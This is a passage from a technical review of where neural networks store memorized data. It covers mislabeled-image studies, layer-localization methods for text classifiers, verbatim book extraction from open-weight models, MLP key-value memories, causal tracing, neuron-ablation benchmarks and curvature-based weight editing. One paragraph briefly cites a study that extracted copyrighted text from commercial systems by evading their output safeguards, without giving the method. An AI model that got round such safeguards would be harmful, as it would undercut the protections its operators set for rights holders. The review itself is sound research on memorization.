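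The experiment identifies critical neurons, whose removal changes the answer, but many more neurons may hold the information in their weights. Suppose a picture of a cat is mislabeled "truck", and 100 neurons each add one point to the score for "truck", while the picture's cat-like features give "cat" 95.5 points. "Truck" leads by 4.5 points, so switching off any five of the 100 neurons changes the answer to "cat". The search would report five critical neurons, although the other 95 also hold part of the label. If the correct label on another picture led by 15.5 points, the same search would have to switch off 16 such neurons.

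The network's top answer probably leads the runner-up by less on mislabeled pictures. Baldock and colleagues found that this lead shrank as prediction depth grew, with a correlation of −0.70 across test pictures, and mislabeled pictures tend to have large prediction depths. The difference between 5.1 and 15.7 neurons may therefore partly reflect this smaller lead. Accuracy on the rest of the training set was also about 10% higher after removing the critical neurons of mislabeled pictures than after removing those of correctly labeled ones, but that could be because the search removed a third as many neurons for the mislabeled ones.

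A critical neuron may not store any of the label. It may only pass along information used to compute the answer, like an attention head that only passes along a passage's opening words. When the predicted label scores only slightly higher than the next one, a change at any of many points in the computation can easily change the prediction.

One check would be to measure the label's probability after the removal, not just the top answer. Suppose a network never trained on the picture would give "truck" a probability of 1%, and training raised this to 99%, which saves 6.6 bits. If removing five neurons leaves "truck" at 45% and "cat" at 50%, the answer has changed but 5.5 of the 6.6 bits remain. Another way is to assign the storing neurons before training, as Maini and colleagues also did with example-tied dropout.

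### Text classifiers

In *Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?*, Dankers and Titov (2024) ran similar tests on text. They fine-tuned four pretrained 12-layer language models (BERT-base, OPT-125m, Pythia-160m and GPT-Neo-125m) on 12 classification tasks. Five tasks involved general language understanding, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The others were sentiment, hate speech and topic classification. In each task, 15% of the training examples had a wrong label. Seven tasks had only two possible labels, so for those the model only had to remember which examples were mislabeled.

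They compared four location methods:

- Layer retraining resets layers to their pretrained weights and trains them on correctly labeled examples only.
- Layer swapping replaces layers with those of a twin model that was trained on the correct labels throughout.
- The gradient method measures which layers would have to change most for the model to forget the wrong labels.
- Probing trains a small classifier on each layer's output to detect whether an example is mislabeled.

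Before using the methods, Dankers and Titov tested them on models in which they knew which layers had memorized the wrong labels. They trained the models on two tasks, letting the task with wrong labels change only two of the 12 layers and the other task change all of them. Swapping and retraining identified the right layers almost every time. The layer ranked highest by the gradient method or by probing was correct only slightly more than 60% of the time. This control favors swapping and retraining because it confines memorization to whole layers, and those methods replace whole layers. Still, few location studies include any such check.

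In ordinary training, changing a single layer affected fewer than 15% of the wrong labels in most combinations of model and task. For the two tasks that Dankers and Titov describe in most detail, fully reversing memorization in OPT required changing seven to ten layers. Early layers mattered more than late ones overall, especially for the language-understanding tasks, while later layers played a larger part in topic classification. The ranking of tasks was largely the same across models. The better a model did on new examples of a task, the deeper the layers that mattered for memorizing that task's wrong labels, with rank correlations of roughly 0.5 to 0.75 across all the models.

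Dankers and Titov also traced how the mislabeled examples moved between the true class and the assigned class from layer to layer. The shift was gradual and began in the early layers. Replacing the bottom six layers with those of the twin model prevented the shift in every task, but replacing the top six prevented it in only a few. This comparison may exaggerate how much the early layers store. The later layers receive all their input through the early ones, so replacing the early layers can also remove information that the later layers need to recognize an example.

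These results are for the mislabeled examples as a group. If each example were stored in one layer, and the examples were divided evenly among eight layers, resetting one layer would remove about 12% of the wrong labels and resetting all eight would remove all of them. That is close to what Dankers and Titov found. They think individual examples are also spread over several layers, but call their evidence preliminary. Maini and colleagues' retraining results are harder to explain by storage in one layer per example, because most single layers could be retrained with almost no loss.

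### Why the answers differ

| Source | Measurement | Layers that stood out |
|---|---|---|
| Stephenson and colleagues | How well classes separate at each layer; accuracy on new pictures after rewinding | Later |
| Baldock and colleagues | Where similar training pictures first share the final answer | Later for mislabeled pictures |
| Maini and colleagues | Wrong labels still given after rewinding or retraining a layer | Varied with network and data |
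| Dankers and Titov | Wrong labels still given after swapping or retraining layers | Early overall, but varied with task |

The results disagree partly because the studies measured different things. Stephenson and colleagues judged rewinding mainly by whether the network recovered its accuracy on new pictures, while Maini and colleagues counted the wrong labels it still gave. The experiments also differed in network, number of classes, share of wrong labels and length of training, so both results could be correct.

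Being able to read a label from a layer does not mean the label is stored there. In *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026) trained a vision transformer on ImageNet, a large photo collection, with its normal labels. They also gave each picture a second, random label, and attached a small classifier after each block of layers to predict it. After the first block, the classifier got almost none of the random labels right, but classifiers after later blocks did well. The classifiers failed on an untrained network, so training had made individual pictures easier to tell apart.

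Becker and colleagues describe this as a direct way to localize memorization. But the transformer's own weights received no gradients from the random labels. Only the added classifiers did, so they stored the links between pictures and random labels, wherever they were attached. The classifiers' accuracy still rose with depth, as it would if later layers stored the links. Similar curves for ordinary wrong labels are therefore weak evidence that later layers store those labels.

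*Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that true labels can still be decoded from the layers of networks that have memorized shuffled labels, without changing any weights. It presents this as evidence against Stephenson and colleagues, but describes their rewinding result backwards, attributing the recovery to the early layers. Both the true and the assigned label can be readable from the same layer, so decoding the true label doesn't rule out that the layer also stores the assigned one.

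In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) studied small transformers trained on addition with 5% of the sums wrong. In the second-to-last layer, they could read the first digit of the correct sum for about half of the memorized errors, and the first digit of the wrong answer for only about a tenth. In the last layer, they could read the wrong digit nearly every time and the correct one almost never. These results resemble the older ones for images, but Du and colleagues also intervened in the computation.

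Their second task had questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" The model has to work out who the mentor is to answer a new question of this kind, but not to repeat a memorized wrong answer. Yet when Du and colleagues erased the signal for the mentor's name from an intermediate layer, the model became worse at both, though less so at repeating memorized wrong answers. The signal is therefore critical to recalling those answers, even though it identifies the mentor and doesn't store the answers themselves.

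In the addition model, Du and colleagues replaced the outputs of MLP neurons with those from a checkpoint saved before the model had memorized the errors. This sharply reduced recall of the wrong sums but left performance on new sums almost intact. Replacing outputs in the higher layers had the largest effect. For the memorized error 3536 + 4028 = 6108, the output of the most influential neuron had dropped from 2.07 to 0.18, while its general pattern of activity for other sums had changed little. Memorization had therefore altered neurons that were also used for correct addition. However, Du and colleagues replaced outputs rather than weights, and a neuron's output can change because weights in earlier layers have changed.

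*Adaptive Label Error Detection* (2026) still relies on the view that later layers overfit more, so it searches for mislabeled data in a network's intermediate layers. It attributes this difference to gradients shrinking as they pass back to the early layers. Stephenson and colleagues had already tested that explanation in VGG-16 and found that early-layer gradients stayed large until well after memorization. The detection method could still work because it only needs layers from which the true class is easy to read.

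Layers and neurons may also be the wrong units to search for memorized labels. *Fisher Rank Inflation* (2026) reports that gradients from wrong labels spread over more directions in weight space than gradients from correct ones, although the effect was weaker in a vision transformer than in convolutional networks. In an associative memory, a fact can have its own direction even if it shares all its weights with other facts. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, used directions to separate memorization from other abilities in vision transformers and language models. They ranked directions in the weights by how sharply the loss curves along them, since it curves more sharply for memorized examples. Editing the weights based on this ranking greatly reduced language models' recitation of memorized data, but it also consistently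 harmed arithmetic and the recall of facts.

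## Finding memorized passages and facts in language models

When researchers mislabel pictures on purpose, they know exactly what the network had to memorize. A released language model may have trained on trillions of tokens, and nobody has a list of the passages it memorized. Researchers have to find those passages before they can search for the weights involved.

### Whole books from released models

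In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) ran more than 3,000 experiments on 200 books and 14 models whose weights anyone can download. As far as their method could detect, most of the models had not memorized most of the books, in whole or in part. Llama 3.1 70B was an exception for a few famous books. Lemley and Cooper report that the text it generated for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* matched their reference copy by 99.2%, and that most of the differences were in formatting and spelling. The reference copy was the British edition, but the model wrote "mom" for "mum", so it had probably memorized an American one. Given the first sentence of *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, the same model produced hundreds of pages of that book almost word for word.

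Commercial products often have safeguards, such as output filters, that may withhold passages the model has memorized. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 study by Ahmed Ahmed and colleagues, who recovered substantial parts of in-copyright books nearly verbatim from commercial systems. This required special prompts and methods of evading the safeguards.

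The model has no copy of the book to consult, so apart from the short prompt, everything specific to the book must come from the weights. But nearly all of Llama's 70 billion weights help compute each token, so a recited page doesn't show which of them store it. Counting the bits needed to store the book hardly narrows down the location. A novel of this length has roughly 100,000 tokens. Even at a generous 10 bits per token, 62,500 weights of 16 bits each could hold it, which is less than one in a million of the model's weights. The book could be stored in a tiny part of the network or spread across all of it.

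How much memorized text can be retrieved from the same weights also depends on the method of generation. Luo and colleagues studied diffusion language models, which start with masked tokens and fill in one or more at each step. With fewer tokens per step, the model can base each prediction on more of the text it has already recovered. They prove that splitting the same sequence of predictions into finer steps never lowers the probability of reproducing a training passage exactly, provided that correct context never makes the remaining tokens harder to predict. In one example, LLaDA-8B, with its weights unchanged, completed an email address from its training data correctly at the finest setting but got it wrong when it filled in every token at once.

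### MLP layers as keys and values

To find the weights involved, researchers have to look inside the model, and most start with the MLP layers. The main reason is a 2021 paper in which Mor Geva and colleagues described these layers as key-value memories. In such a memory, a key matches certain inputs, and a value is what the memory returns when its key matches. A neuron in an MLP layer has a list of incoming weights, $k_i$, and a list of outgoing weights, $v_i$. For an input $x$, the neuron's activity is $h_i = \sigma(k_i \cdot x)$, where $\sigma$ is a simple fixed function, and the layer's output is

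$$o = \sum_i h_i v_i.$$

A neuron's incoming weights act as the key because they determine which inputs activate it, and its outgoing weights act as the value because they are what it adds to the output. For example, a neuron might respond to text about Ireland's capital and raise the score of "Dublin". In 2022, Damai Dai and colleagues reported small sets of "knowledge neurons" that behave this way. Amplifying the neurons they had identified for a fact raised the model's probability for the correct answer.

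The formula alone isn't evidence that each neuron stores its own facts, because it describes every MLP layer of this kind, including one with random weights. It holds whether a fact is localized in a single neuron that responds only to text about Ireland's capital and supplies "Dublin", or distributed across a thousand neurons that each add a thousandth of the answer and also respond to many other texts.

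Nguyen and colleagues found a similar difference in function between attention and the MLP in their one-layer transformers. They showed a trained network 1,000 new random sequences of bits and tested whether a simple classifier could identify the sequence from the attention layer's output at a given position. The classifier's accuracy passed 80% early in training and kept rising. When it used the MLP's output instead, its accuracy stayed well below 50% and eventually fell. Attention seems to supply a key that identifies the sequence, and the MLP seems to turn that key into a prediction of the next bit.

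The network had never trained on those 1,000 sequences, so the attention layer could tell them apart without having stored them. Nguyen and colleagues also froze the attention weights at various points in training and trained only the MLP on new sequences. The better the attention output distinguished the sequences, the more accurately the MLP learned them. The MLP had to store the new sequences because only its weights could change, but in ordinary training attention can store some of the data too.

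### Tracing facts and editing them

In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced causal tracing, a way to search a model for individual facts. It compares three runs of the model on a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of". In the first run, the model gives "Paris" a high probability, and the researchers record its internal numbers at every layer and position. In the second, they add random noise to the embeddings of "Eiffel Tower", which makes "Paris" less likely. In the third, they keep the noise but restore the recorded numbers at one layer and one position, then measure how much of the lost probability returns. If "Paris" has a probability of 80% in the first run, 10% in the second and 45% in the third, restoring those numbers recovers half of the lost probability.

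Meng and colleagues concluded that the model recalls facts in its middle MLP layers as it processes the last token of the subject, here the end of "Tower". They then edited the weights of one of these layers to change facts, for instance so that the model would place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edits succeeded, which seemed to confirm the location.

However, tracing doesn't directly show where a fact is stored. A layer's restored output includes whatever earlier layers computed from the undamaged subject. A strong effect in layer 15 shows that information leading to "Paris" is present there, but weights in layer 5 may have supplied it. Restoring a layer's output also leaves its weights unchanged, so the experiment can't show which of them the answer depends on.

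In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Peter Hase and colleagues tested whether tracing shows which layers to edit. If tracing finds where a fact is stored, edits should work best in the layers where the tracing effect is strongest. Across many facts, however, tracing gave no useful guidance on which MLP layer to edit to replace a fact, and edits often succeeded in layers that tracing had not identified. In one variant of the editing task, the tracing results were related to editing success, but the choice of layer predicted it far better.

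The earlier example of two interchangeable matrices shows why an edit can succeed in the wrong place. The network computes $(A+B)x$, and training has made $A+B$ equal to $M$. Someone who wants the network to compute $M'x$ instead can leave $A$ alone and replace $B$ with

$$B' = B + (M' - M).$$

The edit would work perfectly even if $B$ were zero and $A$ stored every fact, so its success shows that $B$ can override a fact, but not that $B$ stored it. By the same reasoning, the result of Hase and colleagues weakens the case for using edits to confirm tracing, but it doesn't show that tracing finds the wrong layers.

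### Searching for a planted sentence

Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, responded by testing localization separately from editing. They built two benchmarks. In the first, they inserted a sentence into known weights and checked whether a localization method found those weights. In the second, they took a passage that the model had memorized in ordinary training, switched off the neurons that a method picked, and measured what the model forgot. Switching neurons off is a much more limited intervention than editing, because it can't add new information that overrides the old.

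For the first benchmark, Chang and colleagues used 156 sentences defining things that became well known in 2021, such as the gamma variant of the coronavirus. The models' training data predated 2021. For each sentence, they took a fresh copy of the model, picked 1% or 0.1% of its MLP neurons at random, and trained only those neurons' outgoing weights until the model had memorized the sentence. They then tested whether each location method could identify those neurons using only the trained model and the sentence.

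The benchmark compares five methods. Two of them, Slimming and Hard Concrete, come from pruning, which removes parts of a network to make it smaller. They learn multipliers for all neurons at once, so they can account for how neurons work together. The other three score each neuron separately.

For the second benchmark, Chang and colleagues collected 505 memorized passages for each of two Pythia models, whose training data are public, and 105 for GPT2-XL, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters. They held back five passages per model for tuning the methods. Given the opening of a Pythia passage, the model had to reproduce the next 48 tokens almost exactly. The researchers then switched off the chosen neurons and measured the drop in accuracy on that passage and on the other memorized passages. They also measured how much worse the model became at predicting ordinary text. These are the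 main results for GPT2-XL:

| Method | How it scores a neuron | Planted neurons found | Accuracy lost on the target passage | Accuracy lost on other memorized passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | Learned multiplier, pushed toward exactly 0 or 1 | 47.5% | 57.1 points | 4.8 points |
| Slimming | Learned multiplier, pushed toward 0 | 35.4% | 57.8 points | 6.4 points |
| Zero-out | Rise in loss when the neuron alone is off | 14.3% | 46.1 points | 4.8 points |
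| Integrated gradients | Total effect as its activity rises from zero to its actual value | 13.8% | 40.8 points | 3.4 points |
| Activations | Size of its contribution to the layer's output | 7.5% | 29.5 points | 4.7 points |
| Random choice | None | 0.1% | 0.5 points | 0.5 points |

In the planting test, 0.1% of the neurons held the sentence, and each method could select the same share. In the forgetting test, the researchers switched off 0.5% of the neurons in every layer except the lowest, where switching off neurons damaged all memorized text.

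Every method did far better than chance, and the two pruning methods scored highest in both tests. Chang and colleagues say that the two tests rank all five methods in the same order. GPT2-XL's scores follow that order in the planting test and almost follow it in the forgetting test, but the lower ranks change in the Pythia models. In those models, the activation method found more planted neurons than integrated gradients in most comparisons, yet caused less forgetting. A method's success at finding planted information therefore only imperfectly predicts how well it finds what ordinary training has stored.

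The known location is also inexact, because many of the weights trained to store a sentence may not be needed to recall it. In GPT2-XL, 0.1% of the neurons have about 490,000 outgoing weights, and training could change all of them. A 40-token sentence takes about 620 bits even if every token in the model's vocabulary is equally likely at each position, and 39 weights of 16 bits could hold that much. A method that misses unneeded neurons scores lower, even if it finds the ones that are needed. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that some of the planted neurons may not contribute, and they think this explains why every method found a larger share of them when the sentence had 0.1% of the neurons instead of 1%.

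### How much other text is lost

The forgetting test is closer to the definition of localized storage, because it also measures damage to other items. In GPT2-XL, switching off the neurons that Hard Concrete picked reduced accuracy about 12 times as much on the target passage as on the average other passage. In the largest Pythia model, with 6.9 billion parameters, the ratio was only about four. Switching off 0.5% of its neurons lowered accuracy by 57.7 points on the target and by an average of 14.7 points on the other passages. Together, the 499 other passages lost more than 100 times as many correct tokens as the target did.

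Switching off fewer neurons was more selective. With 0.1% switched off, the same Pythia model lost 29.2 points on the target and 3.8 on the others. Integrated gradients also did less damage to the others, but it erased less of the target. No method removed a whole passage without affecting the others.

Switching off the neurons found for one passage harmed GPT2-XL's recall of related passages more than unrelated ones. For example, switching off the neurons for one mailing address made the model worse at reciting other addresses, and passages from poems, Shakespeare and the Bible affected one another. The Hard Concrete method may have failed to separate neurons that belong to different passages. Or the model may use the same neurons for several related passages, in which case no method could separate them. Chang and colleagues leave this open, but they note that some famous quotations appear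 together on web pages, so the model may have learned them together.

In another experiment, Chang and colleagues compared two ways of switching off about 300 neurons in GPT2-XL. Switching off the highest-scoring neurons across 47 layers erased more of the target passage than switching off the same number in any single layer, except one near the bottom, where doing so also badly damaged the other passages. They conclude that memorized information is distributed over many layers. But these results are averages over many passages, as in the experiments on text classifiers, so each passage could still be stored in a single layer that differs from passage to passage.

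These searches cover only MLP neurons. Chang and colleagues assumed that MLP layers matter most for memorized data, so their results can't test that assumption.

### Lower layers or upper layers

Niklas Stoehr and colleagues included attention in their 2024 study, *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models*. They found that gradients in the lower layers were larger for memorized paragraphs than for others, and that one attention head in those layers was strongly associated with memorization. In 2025, Tarun Ram Menta and colleagues reported that deactivating attention in the highest layers reduced memorization while preserving performance on other tasks, which seems to conflict with the earlier result.

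Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier (2025) argue in *Guess or Recall?* that the two groups studied different kinds of memorized text. They found that 54% of Stoehr and colleagues' dataset was computer code. Strict syntax makes code easier to continue from its opening, so the model can produce much of it without recalling that particular file.

To test this explanation, Dentan and colleagues used a published list of passages for which Pythia models, prompted with the first 32 tokens, reproduce the next 32 exactly. For each passage, they collected the attention weights, which determine how much each position draws on every earlier one. The model computes these weights anew for each text, so they aren't parameters. The researchers then trained small image-recognition networks to sort the grids of weights into categories.

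Dentan and colleagues compared 54 ways of defining the categories. A well-known scheme by USVSN Sai Prashanth and colleagues divides memorized passages into those repeated many times in the training data, those that follow a repeating or counting pattern, and the rest. Together with a category for unmemorized text, this gives four. The image networks scored only 64.7% on the category they found hardest. (The score, called F1, combines the share of a category's passages that the network finds with the share of its guesses that are right.)

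The best scheme had three categories, and the lowest score was 89.0%. The first category is text that the model hasn't memorized. The second, "guess", contains memorized passages whose opening largely determines the continuation, for instance because much of the passage repeats. The third, "recall", contains all other memorized passages. Duplication in the training data makes memorization more likely, but the number of copies didn't help to define the best categories.

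The researchers next looked for the layers the image networks relied on. For guessed passages, the evidence was strongest in the lower layers and peaked at layer 6 of Pythia 12B. Attention there often linked a token to an earlier repetition of the same text. For recalled passages, the evidence was strongest in the last layers, where tokens attended mainly to the few just before them. The middle layers were most useful for recognizing unmemorized text. These results could explain why Menta and colleagues could deactivate attention in high layers without much damage to general ability.

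The categories matter for any study of storage, because a passage that the model guesses doesn't need much storage of its own. The evidence about where the model stores passages is weaker. A repeated phrase could produce the same attention pattern in a text the model has never seen, so the image networks may be detecting a kind of text more than a kind of storage. Attention patterns also show how information moves, and the weights that hold a passage could be elsewhere. Dentan and colleagues left out MLP layers and describe their method as indirect. They suggest ablating attention separately for guessed and recalled passages, which would be a stronger test.

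*Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) complicates the explanation based on code. The researchers also studied memorized passages in Pythia models, but they removed code and repetitive text from their sample and still found that the lower layers were the most involved in memorization during training. Unlike Dentan and colleagues, they measured how changes to the weights affected the model's predictions, and they included MLP layers as well as attention. So the lower layers could change most when the model memorizes a passage, even if attention in the upper layers has the more distinctive pattern when the model recites it.

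Eichin and colleagues then changed a small set of highly influential parameters in the trained model, most of them in lower attention and MLP layers, and the model stopped reciting the memorized passages. This is stronger evidence than a gradient or an attention pattern because it shows that the recitation depended on these parameters. But parameters in lower layers can be critical to reciting a passage without storing it, and if storage were localized, the change should also leave other text largely intact.

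Their study also exposed a weakness in the strict definition of memorization, because a single wrong token makes a 32-token continuation fail even when the model retains almost all the information about it. When Eichin and colleagues reran the test on passages sampled from the published list, between 10% and 20% failed. Only a small fraction of the tokens differed, probably because tiny numerical differences between computers had changed which token scored highest.

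### Recitation and general language ability

Jing Huang, Diyi Yang and Christopher Potts found in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) that certain tokens in the opening of a memorized passage act as triggers. In the lower layers, the model's internal numbers at these positions already encode some of the important tokens to come. The model then fills in the rest using its ordinary language ability, so the passage may have no single location.

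A model that has memorized a sentence ending "the ship left the harbor at dawn" might retrieve "ship", "harbor" and "dawn" from information specific to that sentence, and supply "the" and "at" because English grammar makes them likely. Resetting the weights that encode "harbor" would break the recitation, but so would damaging the weights the model uses to put "the" before nouns in general. In an ablation that measures only exact recitation, both sets of weights would appear to store the sentence.

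Recitation is entangled with general ability, but the stored information may still be localized. A small group of weights could hold the three unusual words, even though reciting the full sentence requires much of the network. However, Huang and colleagues found several triggers spread through a passage, which makes it less likely that a whole paragraph is stored in one small location.

Their work also casts doubt on reports that models memorize text from only a few appearances. Dentan and colleagues cite their finding that most supposed examples of this had near-copies elsewhere in the training data or followed a template. A model can therefore see a passage, or close variants of it, many more times than a search for exact duplicates suggests.

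### Separating directions instead of neurons

If memorized passages share neurons with one another and with general ability, a search for the neurons that store a passage will always find neurons that also serve other functions. The directions that Merullo and colleagues studied can be separate even if they use all the same weights.

The method ranks directions in weight space by curvature, a measure of how quickly the loss rises as the weights move away from their trained values. The loss on a single memorized example often curves sharply, because a small change in the weights can ruin an exact answer. Averaging over many examples shrinks this curvature if each example depends on a different direction. Suppose 1,000 memorized examples each have their own direction, with a curvature of 100 for that example's loss and zero for all the others. The average curvature in each of these directions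 is only 0.1. A direction that every example uses, with a curvature of 1 for each, has an average of 1. Ranking by average curvature therefore places directions used for shared abilities above those used for memorized details.

Merullo and colleagues applied this to OLMo-2 7B, an open language model. They ran it on about 20 million tokens and, for each MLP weight matrix $W$, recorded the numbers going in, $a$, and the gradient of the loss with respect to the numbers coming out, $g$. They averaged these to get two smaller matrices:

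$$A = \mathbb{E}[aa^\top], \qquad G = \mathbb{E}[gg^\top].$$

Next, they split each matrix into its eigenvectors, which are perpendicular directions ranked by a number called an eigenvalue. An eigenvector $v_j$ of $A$ has a large eigenvalue $\mu_j$ if inputs often vary along it. An eigenvector $u_i$ of $G$ has a large eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ if the loss is sensitive to changes along it. Each pair of eigenvectors gives one direction in the weights, $u_i v_j^\top$, with a curvature of approximately $\lambda_i\mu_j$. This approximation, known as K-FAC, avoids calculating how every pair of weights affects the loss, which would be impractical in a large model.

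The weight matrix is a sum of these directions:

$$W = \sum_{i,j} C_{ij}\, u_i v_j^\top, \qquad C_{ij} = u_i^\top W v_j.$$

The researchers edited the model by keeping the highest-curvature directions that together made up 60% of the total curvature and setting the other coefficients $C_{ij}$ to zero. They did this to two of the three MLP matrices in each of layers 23, 24 and 25 of 32.

Before editing the model, the researchers checked whether memorized text used the flatter directions more. At the input to the MLP in layer 22, the flattest half of the directions responded 23.1% more strongly to memorized text than to other text, on average. The most curved tenth responded 26% more strongly to the other text. These differences are far from a clean separation between the two kinds of text, but the edit still had a large effect.

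| Edit | Web passages still recited exactly | Historical quotations still recited exactly | Perplexity on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.04 |
| Curvature | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.84 |
| Singular values | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.49 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.59 |

Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better. The rise from 19.04 to 22.84 means that encoding ordinary text with the model takes about 0.26 more bits per token. The edit therefore removed recitation but also somewhat damaged the model's general ability to predict text.

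BalancedSubnet, an earlier method, uses examples of memorized and ordinary text to learn which individual MLP weights to switch off. Merullo and colleagues trained it on 500 memorized web passages and tested it on 500 others, where recitation fell to 6%. The weights it switched off were therefore probably important for reciting many web passages, rather than each group of weights holding one particular passage. The model could still recite most of the quotations, so different kinds of memorized text may depend on different weights. However, it had to produce only eight tokens of each quotation, compared with 48 of each web passage, and a short continuation is easier to get right after some weights are switched off.

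The curvature edit didn't need labeled examples to calculate the directions, but Merullo and colleagues did use memorized passages to choose which layers to edit. The comparison with singular values also weakens the case for curvature in particular. The singular-value edit separates a matrix's directions by size alone, without using any data. At its best settings, it removed half of the directions in one matrix in layer 21 and a few in two others, and it did about as well as the curvature edit in layers 23 to 25. Since two edits in different layers had nearly the same effect, the success of either one doesn't show where the passages were stored.

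The curvature edit had a clearer advantage in a smaller language model and in image classifiers. In a vision transformer trained with 10% of its labels randomized, editing only the first and last of the 12 MLP layers this way reduced recall of the random labels from 81.6% to 3.5%. The model then gave the true label for 66.5% of the mislabeled pictures, compared with 58.9% after the singular-value edit. Accuracy on new pictures rose from 67.0% to 71.7%, so memorization in this model was largely separable from the ability to classify pictures.

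### What else the curvature edit removed

In the language model, abilities declined in a fairly regular order. Merullo and colleagues compared scores after the edit with those before it:

| Kind of task | Share of original score retained |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text provided | 93–99% |
| Questions answered from memory | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic | 66–74% |
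| Exact recitation | 3–16% |

Both kinds of questions require the model to understand the question and produce an answer, but only one requires it to recall the fact from its weights. The model kept most of its ability to answer when it could read the fact, and lost more when it had to recall it. This suggests that stored facts use some of the same directions as memorized passages.

Accuracy fell more on rarer facts. It changed little on questions about a country's largest city but fell by 78% on the names of company chief executives. The ranking of facts by how common they are is only approximate, because it came from a model trained on different data. But the result fits the way the method works, since a fact that seldom appears contributes little to the average curvature, so its directions are likely to rank low.

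The losses in arithmetic are harder to interpret. In a word problem about the total number of sheep in three cities, the edited model correctly worked out that the cities had 20, 80 and 160 sheep, but added these up to 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues think the model may have memorized the answers to many sums, or may have a precise method for addition that few other tasks use. Flat directions are therefore best understood as rarely used ones. Some support recitation, but others may be rarely used because they perform an unusual calculation.

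The edit also made passages harder to retrieve but didn't erase all the information about them. On the web passages, the edited model reproduced an average of 6.6 tokens exactly. When the researchers shifted the position of the prompt, the average rose to 13.3. Huang and colleagues had found larger increases after two other methods of making models forget text, from 19 to 35 tokens and from 23 to 36. A prompt can't add information to the weights, so the weights must still have contained some of the "forgotten" text. Merullo and colleagues don't claim to have removed memories completely, and they expect memorized text to resurface if the edited model is trained further.

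## Conditions under which memorized data can be separated

Searches of released language models tend to find memorized passages in neurons that the model also uses for other text. This may not be true of all memorized data, because most of the passages in those searches were ordinary prose, which shares its grammar and vocabulary with the rest of the training data, while a canary shares almost nothing with it. *Memorization Sinks* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2025) compared the two by training networks to memorize each.

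### Natural stories and random canaries

The researchers used a transformer with about 344 million parameters and two datasets built from TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Both datasets included 20,000 stories that appeared once. One also included 100 stories that appeared 128 times each. The other included 100 stories that each had a string of random tokens attached and appeared 128 times with that string.

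After training, they ranked the neurons in each layer with two of the methods that Chang and colleagues had tested, Hard Concrete pruning and integrated gradients, and switched off the highest-ranked ones. They measured forgetting by how much the loss rose on the repeated text, and damage by how much it rose on new stories. Integrated gradients erased the canaries very effectively but erased the natural stories less well. Pruning erased neither kind of text well. Both methods did more damage when the target was natural stories than when it was canaries.

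Lack of capacity can't explain the difficulty with natural stories. The training data contained about 16 million tokens in 32,800 story appearances, or about 490 tokens per story. Even at a generous 16 bits per token, 100 stories contain fewer than 800,000 bits. Allen-Zhu and Li's models stored about 1 bit per parameter after 100 exposures, and at that rate this network could hold 344 million bits.

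Besides being less natural than children's stories, canaries carry more information per token because their tokens are random, so memorizing one may leave a larger trace for a location method to find. The network may also store natural stories in separate directions that span multiple neurons. These two methods can't detect such directions because they select whole neurons.

### A proof for a linear network

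Ghosal and colleagues also argue from theory that gradient descent can favor entangled storage even when separate storage is available. They consider a network of two matrices, $f(x) = W_2W_1x$, trained on many ordinary examples and one repeated example that it has to memorize. Each input consists of general features, which other examples share, and a mark. The repeated example's mark is perpendicular to all the other marks.

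Let $W^*$ be the smallest matrix that fits the ordinary examples, where size means the sum of the squared entries. Let $\Delta$ be the change in output needed to memorize the extra example, and let $m$ be that example's mark, with length one. The separated solution is

$$W_{\text{sep}} = W^* + \Delta m^\top.$$

The added term is an outer product, as in an associative memory, and its key contains only the mark. Subtracting this term erases the memorized example without changing the output for any other example.

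The proof uses an earlier result that gradient flow, from a certain kind of starting point, ends at the smallest matrix that fits all the data. The separated solution has size $\|W^*\|^2 + \|\Delta\|^2$. If a mixed solution spreads $\Delta$ over $r$ directions that $W^*$ already uses and one new direction, each direction gets a share of about $\|\Delta\|/(r+1)$, and the squares of these shares add up to only $\|\Delta\|^2/(r+1)$. The proof assumes that $W^*$ is small enough that the remaining terms don't cancel this advantage, and that $\Delta$ is longer than one and perpendicular to every output of $W^*$. Under these assumptions, the separated solution isn't the smallest, so gradient flow doesn't end there.

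A network with two weights, which is not in their paper, illustrates the idea. Suppose the memorized example has one general feature and one mark, both equal to 1, and the output must rise by 1. A weight of 1 on the mark alone gives a sum of squared weights of 1, while a weight of 1/2 on each gives 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2. Gradient descent from zero finds the second solution because both weights always receive the same gradient. Erasing the memory then means changing the weight on the general feature, which alters the output for every other example with that feature.

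In the same network, a canary would barely activate the general feature. If that feature's activation were 0.1 instead of 1, the mark would supply 99% of the output, and storage would be almost completely separate. This agrees with the experiment, although the theorem doesn't distinguish canaries from stories. It requires the memorized example to be "natural" without defining the word.

The proof compares the sizes of the separated and mixed solutions, but it assumes that some mixed solution fits all the data. The example with two weights shows how this can fail. If the data also include an ordinary example that has the general feature but no mark, and its output must stay at zero, then the weight on the general feature must be zero. The mark must then supply the whole output, and gradient descent reaches the separated solution. More generally, no mixed solution fits all the data if the ordinary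 examples determine the output for every combination of general features. Whether storage is separate in this linear model therefore depends partly on how tightly the ordinary examples constrain the weights on the general features.

Ghosal and colleagues suggest that entanglement is inherent to current training methods. The theorem is too narrow to support that, since it covers a single memorized example in a linear network trained until it fits the data perfectly. Their canary results are also evidence that entanglement varies with the data.

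### Neurons reserved for each example

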